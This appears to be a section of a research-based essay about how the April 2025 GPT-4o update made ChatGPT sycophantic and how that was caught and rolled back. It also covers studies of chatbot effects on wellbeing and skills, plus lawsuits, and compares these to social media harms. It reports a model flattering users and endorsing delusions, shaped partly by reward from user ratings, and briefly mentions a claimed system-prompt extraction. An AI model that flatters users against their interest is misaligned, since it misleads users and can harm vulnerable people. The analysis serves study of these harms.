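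The Australian government compares its limit to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is a reasonable answer to the complaint that some teenagers get around the rule, since a drinking age can be useful without stopping every teenager. A limit can also change what seems normal. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, although publicity about the law may explain the drop as well as the law itself. But the comparison assumes that social media's harm to children is as well established as alcohol's, when most of the better studies find that its average effect on them is small or uncertain.

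Opponents also raise concerns that don't depend on the science. The rights group in the High Court argues that the law takes away young Australians' freedom of political communication, and Reddit objects on privacy grounds. The mother of a boy who was once a plaintiff told reporters that children would not learn to recognize dangers online. Before the limit began, one child in eSafety's survey worried about losing touch with people overseas, and another used Snapchat to swap shifts at work.

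The early evidence of harm is about as thin as the evidence of benefits, but some of it is worrying. More parents are now unaware that their children use social media, especially parents of girls and of children under 13, so they are less likely to notice if something goes wrong. A badly enforced limit could also leave some children worse off than no limit, because those who evade it by listing an adult's age may not get the safeguards Meta has built into its accounts for teenagers.

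## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a harm noticed in days

OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to ChatGPT within days, whereas Facebook did not stop rewarding angry reactions until nearly two years after one of its researchers had linked negative comments to clicks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began restoring the previous one on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two explanations of the update.

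Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against the user's interest. OpenAI did not catch it in its checks before the release, and a milder form lasted for months after the rollback.

### How users' ratings became a reward signal

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's second explanation, describes two further stages. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers, written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers to a prompt. Each answer gets a rating based on several scores, called reward signals, and training makes the model more likely to write highly rated answers. The signals cover whether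 an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

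A new signal can weaken an old one without anyone touching the old one, because only their relative weights matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on ratings, the total is:

total = (1 − w) × quality + w × rating

| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
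|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

At a weight of 0.3 training still favours candour, and at 0.4 it favours flattery, although the definition of quality has not changed.

The update also changed how the model handled fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory could plausibly have this effect, since a model that has access to a user's opinions has more to agree with. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a 2025 paper reporting that the context of an interaction often increases sycophancy.

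But ratings probably did not create the tendency toward sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly published models after each stage of training. Before any training on people's preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were small, and none learned from the ratings of hundreds of millions of users, so the study can't show how much the ratings added to GPT-4o's sycophancy. But it suggests that GPT-4o would still have been rather agreeable without them.

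### From release to rollback

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Engineers built many candidate versions of the update, narrowed them down to a handful, and chose one known internally as HH. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

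Users complained almost immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other complaints were more serious, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported outright delusions and destructive ideas.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation) because this was quicker than replacing the model. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the earlier prompt, which included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

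In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. In a second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI described the reward signals and each check that had failed.

### Why the checks did not stop the update

OpenAI had tested the update in four ways. Its offline evaluations put fixed sets of questions to the model on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm by malicious users, along with bad answers on subjects such as suicide.

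The gap existed even though sycophancy was a known problem. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The third check was an A/B test on a small number of users. They preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This counted in the update's favour, but people can prefer a chatbot that serves them worse. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those given a chatbot that agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, but those given one that challenged them felt they had learned more and explained their thinking at greater length. The third chatbot, a popular model with no special instructions,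 had much the same effect as the agreeable one.

A larger study, published in Science in March 2026, found harm to people other than the user. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reports that 2,405 people took part. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologize. On one exploratory measure, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% without the flattery. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and wanted to use it again, so it would do well on a test that counts returning users.

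The last check was by OpenAI's own experts, who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says that the experts did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If they are right, some staff had already identified the problem, and OpenAI's account understates how much it knew. In both accounts, the company launched the update because trial users liked it, despite the experts' doubts. Knowing earlier might not have prevented the mistake, since the company gave too little weight to what it already knew.

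### What made the correction fast

The fault was easy to notice because it appeared in individual answers. Anyone could post a screenshot of the cereal café conversation, and anyone else could ask the same question and compare the answers. The number of users helped too. If only one in 100,000 of the 500 million weekly users had complained publicly, there would have been 5,000 complaints.

The cause was also easy to establish, because the behaviour changed for everyone within two days, at the same time as OpenAI released the update. OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could restore that before working out which part of the update was responsible. It also had a commercial reason to hurry, since its most vocal users hated the update.

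By Sunday, OpenAI knew how the model behaved, but not how its flattery had affected users. Finding out would have required following users over time, as researchers have since done in trials of longer chatbot use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. The feedback delay was therefore about three days for the update's effect on ChatGPT's answers, and much longer for its effect on users.

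### The milder version that stayed

A sceptic can object that OpenAI caught the update only because it was so blatant, and that a milder change would have passed the same checks and stayed. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert reads 200 answers from an updated model whose previous version flattered people in 5% of answers. If the update raises the rate to 30%, the expert sees about 60 flattering answers instead of 10. If it raises the rate to 7%, the expert sees about 14, which could easily be chance. An automated test of 20,000 answers would find about 1,400 instead of 1,000, far too large a difference to be chance. So a milder fault is hard to notice by reading a few hundred answers but fairly easy to detect with a test designed for it, and OpenAI had no such test among its release checks.

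Events after the rollback are better evidence. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. The company kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August, more than three months after the rollback.

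OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that much of GPT-4o's sycophancy remained in August. On an offline test where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early trials on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users, which means GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic three to four times as often.

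Harm to users became public slowly during these months. In March, Altman and other executives had received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But reports of harm from chatbots were few until summer 2025, when they increased sharply, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Hill and Valentino-DeVries eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

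These cases do not prove that sycophancy caused the crises. Some of the people might have become ill anyway, and reporters find the worst cases, not a random sample. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But that estimate used data from after GPT-5's release, and it does not separate people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already unwell.

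The objection therefore largely holds for the checks OpenAI had in April 2025. But late discovery is only part of the reason, because OpenAI kept the model even after Altman acknowledged the milder fault within days of the rollback.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but restored it within 24 hours after paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Others had practical reasons, such as needing more time to move their creative work to another model.

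OpenAI then made GPT-5 friendlier. In an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Sycophancy was worth testing for, because a paper published in Nature in April 2026 found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

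OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. Developers could still use it, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had begun building their own versions. Engineers could replace the model in a day, but removing it for good took another six months because some people had become attached to it.

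### New rules, new tests and recent results

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence was an expert's impression and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes.

For GPT-5, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This addresses the cause directly, but by John Wentworth's argument it may remove only the flattery the score detects. OpenAI does not specify whether the favourable test results used the same scoring method as training. If they did, the results may overstate the improvement.

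Independent sycophancy tests help with this, but they measure different things. Yang and colleagues used three of these tests, and the table shows the range of scores for the finished versions of their three models.

| Test | What counts as sycophantic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Abandoning a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects | 43–68% |
| Perez | Taking the user's side on a question of opinion | 92–94% |
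| ELEPHANT | Validating the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise | 74–87% |

A model that chose sides at random would score about 50% on the opinion test, so a score above 90% shows a strong tendency. These models are much smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots, but larger models have the same fault. In the Science study, 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told users they had acted rightly in about 88% of their answers, compared with 39% for people who answered the same questions.

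Companies report progress. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), an online fact-check. But a model can improve on one kind of sycophancy and not on another. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) explains that SYCON Bench measures how readily a model changes its position under sustained pressure. On an April 2026 version of this test, listed by Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, GPT-5.2 had a sycophancy rate of 53%, GPT-4o 34% and Gemini 3 Flash 68%. With 100 cases per model, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two OpenAI models. A newer model may flatter less but give way more easily in an argument, although one small test is weak evidence for that.

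OpenAI has also begun to test for harms that develop over a long conversation. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes tests in which software simulates a vulnerable user and the conversation develops with each reply. These tests cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, where a model encourages a user to depend on it. The card's main safety tests do not include a separate test for sycophancy.

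Another way to forecast how a new model will behave is to replay old conversations with it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues removed the older model's reply from real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write one, and used software to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional reliance, but not sycophancy. They forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, slightly fewer than the previous model's 12.6, but the real rate was 32.1.

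The forecast predicted that the behaviour would become slightly less common, but it became two and a half times as common. The method did better on average, and Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. Measurements of real conversations from GPT-5.4's first weeks also revealed the increase. That is a short delay for detecting a change too small for any one user to notice, but the measurements again covered the model's replies, not what happened to the people who read them.

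OpenAI also looks for faults that nobody has thought to list. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a language model to find them from users' responses. This should work best for faults that users object to, and less well for flattery, which many users like.

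## What studies of chatbot use over weeks and months have found

OpenAI learned within days how its April 2025 update had changed ChatGPT's answers, but not how it had affected users. Several teams have studied how chatbots affect people, in trials lasting five days to four weeks and in two follow-ups of about a year. Most found little or no effect on loneliness or well-being, but clearer effects on how people feel about the chatbot.

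### The first three weeks

Some early results favoured chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to an AI companion every day for a week reported feeling less lonely after their conversations. But a rating taken straight after a friendly chat may only reflect brief relief.

A longer trial found no lasting benefit and no harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial involved 183 people and lasted 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships with others. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against companions being addictive for everyone, although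 people who seek out such an app may react differently from people assigned to use one.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations makes people feel closer to it. In the study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user based on a survey, and a third's had no information about the user. Over the five days, people's views of the chatbot's usefulness and their closeness to it changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalized.

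The most worrying result is that people who used a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contact than people who used a neutral one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction was 5.51 with the flattering version and 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 SD. People with the flattering version spent as much time with others as before, but had become nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family.

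Ibrahim and colleagues think that a chatbot that understands people without effort makes friends seem less understanding by comparison. But the flattering chatbot did not make people feel less understood by others or affect their emotional well-being. The conversations were also about unwise things users had done or were considering, where flattery differs most from neutral advice, so the result may overstate the effect of flattery in ordinary use.

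Flattery also has an advantage in the market. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they did not say its advice was more useful.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the best-known trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues worked with OpenAI and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

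People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. But the researchers did not assign people to different amounts of use. Someone whose closest friend moved away in the second week might become lonelier and then talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for that.

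The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The random assignment allows a fair comparison between versions of the chatbot. In March 2025 the researchers reported that people who used a voice version were less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. But this comparison adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, which depended on the version they had, so it was no longer purely a comparison of random groups. The revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

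Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed the same trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* and found that people's preferences for emotional support shifted from humans towards AI, but only when their conversations became personal. In two further experiments, the researchers asked people whether they would rather tell a human or an AI about an emotional experience, then picked the partner at random. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had first asked for a human. This could help someone who has nobody to talk to but harm someone who stops calling their friends.

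### What a trial of 981 people can detect

Small trials can miss effects of the size that researchers found for social media. If 981 people are divided into three equal groups, each has 327 people. By the formula in the first section, a comparison between two of the groups can reliably detect an effect of:

d = √(15.7 / 327) ≈ 0.22 SD

Staying off Facebook for about five extra weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD. This comparison could reliably detect a chatbot's effect only if it were more than three times as large. The reported benefit of giving a chatbot a voice was only about 0.05 SD.

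The calculation assumes that researchers measure people only at the end. Adjusting for a measurement at the start makes a trial more sensitive, as it did in the Facebook feed experiments. If scores at the start and end correlate at r, the smallest detectable effect is multiplied by √(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is 0.6, and the trial could detect an effect of about 0.13 SD, which is still twice the Facebook effect.

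The table shows the first calculation for five trials, assuming equal groups. The last trial, by Kirk and colleagues, compared warm chatbots with cold ones.

| Trial | Length | People per group | Detectable effect without baseline measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 331 | 0.22 SD |
| Replika and word games | 21 days | 92 | 0.41 SD |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 341 | 0.21 SD |
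| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | 327 | 0.22 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 811 | 0.14 SD |

Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of 0.30 SD, using stricter requirements than the formula does. Even when one of these teams reports no effect on well-being, chatbot use could still have an effect, good or bad, as large as that of social media. The result on flattery, an effect of 0.20 SD, may be an overestimate because it is close to the limit of what the trial could detect.

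### A chatbot built to seek a relationship

The largest of these trials was almost sensitive enough to detect an effect as small as Facebook's. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an openly published model to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user.

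The warm versions had an early advantage that faded. After the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. They also put people in a better mood immediately after a conversation, by 2.5 points on average, but this benefit declined over the month. Developers commonly train models on ratings of single conversations, and here such ratings would have overestimated how much people would like the warm versions later.

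Attachment lasted longer. Users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. This sadness grew over the month, although people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they consider an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. But some attachment may be harmless, since people also miss a radio presenter whose programme ends.

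Users' well-being did not detectably change over the month. The difference in emotional health between users of the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of ±0.05. With that margin, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.07 SD, so it is good evidence against a large average effect of a chatbot's warmth over four weeks, at least for a general population.

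The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than warmth. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed British politics, a difference as large as the effect of leaving Facebook. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to a chatbot only once. Emotional health was about the same in the emotional group as in this comparison group, and slightly better in the political group. They interpret this as a benefit that the emotional group missed rather than a harm it suffered, but they had not assigned people randomly between the two studies.

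Commercial chatbots are already fairly warm. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 was slightly below the moderate level of warmth that produced the most attachment. Making chatbots warmer would not necessarily increase attachment, because people liked the warmest version less and became less attached to it.

### After a year

None of the trials lasted more than four weeks. A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using the site.

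Heavier chatbot use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, but there was an indirect link. People who used chatbots heavily at first tended to continue, and those who were using them heavily at the second survey had lower well-being. Through this path, someone one standard deviation above average in early use would have an estimated later well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. Heavy users also spent less time with other people, which accounted for much of the difference in well-being.

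That could happen because the chatbot replaces friends, or because people turn to a chatbot after losing touch with their friends. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they can't show which changed first. About half of the participants had already used the site for more than a year when the study began, so their starting scores include any effect of that use. As with short videos, there is no baseline from before people used the product.

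Another problem is that the team could no longer contact nearly 60% of the original group, who had left the website that recruited them. At the start of the study, the people who later returned used chatbots less intensively and had lower well-being than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only for those they had measured. They also don't know how Character.AI changed during the study, a problem that studies of YouTube share.

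*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), a smaller follow-up study, suggests that why people use a chatbot matters more than how much they use it. The study followed up with 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which some had used a chatbot daily for social and emotional purposes. This use had increased attachment but not dependence. A year later, people who had been more strongly motivated to use AI reported more problematic use, such as difficulty controlling it. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did, even for people whose original motive was practical.

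This could help a company identify users at risk, but Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end of the study. Some participants may already have struggled to control their use when they described their motives, so the study can't show that the problem developed during the year.

### Skills after the help has gone

Researchers can measure skills more directly than moods, by taking the chatbot away and giving people a test. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

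People who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 73% and skipped 11%. The researchers treated skipping as giving up because there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

Part of this gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying answers. In a second experiment, they screened people with a test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who had used AI still skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers report that the overall pattern also held in a third experiment, which used reading comprehension. The evidence that using AI lowers performance immediately afterwards is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes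 people give up more easily.

The losses were concentrated among people who had asked the AI for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The two groups had done similarly well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in how much they cared about learning.

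Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after removing the AI, so the effect could be gone by the next day. If it instead builds up over months of use, it matters a great deal for education. Participants also had no financial reason to answer correctly, and some may have been annoyed at losing the AI.

A trial that tested people again after a week found a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A few of them broke the rules during that test, which the researchers calculate could explain about a fifth of the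 gain.

A week later, in a second test with no recorded rule-breaking, the AI group scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The AI group's new essays, which they also wrote without AI, were better too.

The way people used AI again seemed to matter. Students who asked for explanations kept an advantage after a week, while those who had AI write for them did not. But the second group made up only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten students, so this comparison is weak.

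The results of the two sets of experiments probably differ because they gave people different reasons to think. The students had a fixed time to study, knew that a test was coming, and could win money by doing well. The adults working on fractions could type "answer?" and move on. People learn fractions by practising them, and those with AI practised less. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. Many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors that held back answers, which ordinary chatbots usually don't do.

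Few studies have tracked skill over many months. Suh and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early improvements in performance hid a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. A hospital that measured only how well its doctors performed with AI would not notice such a loss until the AI was unavailable.

### Rare and severe harm

Averages are a poor guide to the worst cases. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated how many of them showed possible signs of serious distress in a given week.

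| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures include people whose distress had nothing to do with ChatGPT. Some of the people OpenAI counted may have been looking for help, and some may have found it. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a chatbot helped prevent suicide.

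Rare signs are also hard to count. Suppose 700 of a million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and software correctly flagged 90% of them (630 people) but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else (999 people). The software would report a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%, and most of the people it flagged would have shown no such signs. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in method could change its figures considerably.

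Lawsuits describe individual cases in much more detail. The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI over his suicide in August 2025, and seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. By 1 December 2026, the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the most recent, a father says that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to the death of his 15-year-old child.

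Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The attorneys general mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. They also argue that sycophancy and imitated emotion manipulate users and make them dependent, which resembles the argument in the earlier cases against Meta.

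These cases are unresolved, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The complaints are allegations, and a court would have to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to each death. ChatGPT saves its replies, which gives these families evidence that families suing over a recommender system usually lack. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged someone, but not what that person would have done without the encouragement.

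### Why severe cases surface before small average changes

The first of these lawsuits came less than three years after ChatGPT's release, but researchers still can't say whether months of ordinary use make people slightly happier or unhappier. Severe cases surface sooner because families notice a death or a psychotic episode, look for a reason, and can take the conversations to a doctor, a reporter or a lawyer. If a product with 800 million users caused such a crisis in only one user in a million, there would be 800 cases, and eight would become public even if only one family in a hundred spoke publicly.

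A trial would probably miss a harm that rare. By OpenAI's estimate, fewer than one in a random group of 981 ChatGPT users would, on average, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Ethics boards also require researchers to monitor participants, which makes a crisis less likely in a trial than at home.

If ChatGPT lowered every user's well-being by a small amount, such as 0.06 SD, no user would have an incident to report, and only a large trial could detect the change. Without baseline measures, the trial would need about 4,400 people in each group, more than any of the trials described here included.

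Severe cases are good evidence that something may be wrong, but they can't show how common the harm is. Some cases stay unknown because families never read the conversations or don't want a public case. But when a product has this many users, some will die by suicide soon after using it even if the product has no effect on them.

Lawsuits cannot reveal deaths that a chatbot prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80,000 users a year would die by suicide if ChatGPT did not exist. If ChatGPT contributes to 500 further deaths and prevents 100, the total rises to 80,400. If it prevents 2,000 instead, the total falls to 78,500. The same 500 families could sue in either case, their claims would be equally serious, and OpenAI would have just as much reason to fix the behaviour that contributed to those deaths.

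## Does the lesson carry over to language models?

The argument from recommender systems is that real harm went uncorrected because people learned of it late, that language models share the conditions that caused the delay, and that nobody can therefore rely on fixing their slow harms after release. The table gives the dates needed to test this argument. In it, a sound public measurement is published research that compares a system with an alternative or with an earlier period, and a correction is the first change directed at the suspected harm, whether or not it worked.

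| Case | Change | First internal sign | First sound public measurement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking | January 2018 | Summer 2018 | None, but rough outside estimates in 2022 and 2026 | 2020, in part |
| YouTube's watch-time objective | March 2012 | By 2016 | None of the old system; 2022 and 2023 for its successor | January 2019 |
| Twitter's ranked feed | 2016 | Unclear | October 2021 for posts shown, February 2026 for opinions | None known |
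| Social media and young people's mental health | From 2004 | By 2020 at Meta | 2022, for early Facebook | Australian age limit, December 2025 |
| Short videos and attention | 2018 | Unclear | None | Australian age limit, December 2025 |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Before release | None, but users' examples within days | 28 April 2025 |
| Milder flattery in GPT-4o | By late March 2025 | By late April 2025 | August 2025, for its answers | August 2025 |

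Facebook and YouTube changed their systems before outsiders had measured the harm, so they did not need public research to act. But their changes did not necessarily fix the problem. In February 2021, for example, Facebook began to reduce political content. Zaman and colleagues estimate that the pages and groups people followed published about half a percent fewer political posts afterwards, and that the political share of their posts did not change. These estimates cover only what pages and groups published, so people may still have seen less politics in their feeds.

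When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen group of nearly two million daily users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared the two and found that the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries it covered. Researchers on YouTube lacked such a comparison group, but even with one, no result was published for about five years, and that result concerned which posts people saw. Another four years passed before anyone published an experiment on how the feed affected people's opinions.

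### How strong the evidence of harm is

Vendrov and Nixon made an early case that recommender systems were doing serious damage. In a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited resources, they argued for more work on making these systems serve users' values. They called the systems "extremely addictive" and listed side effects including harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization.

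They also estimated the size of the problem. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, as much time as 100 million people have in a day. If a better system would improve that time by 1%, the yearly loss is:

100 million years × 0.01 = 1 million years of healthy life

The companies had published figures for the hours, but the 1% was an assumption. Vendrov and Nixon acknowledged that the true harm could be a hundred times larger or smaller.

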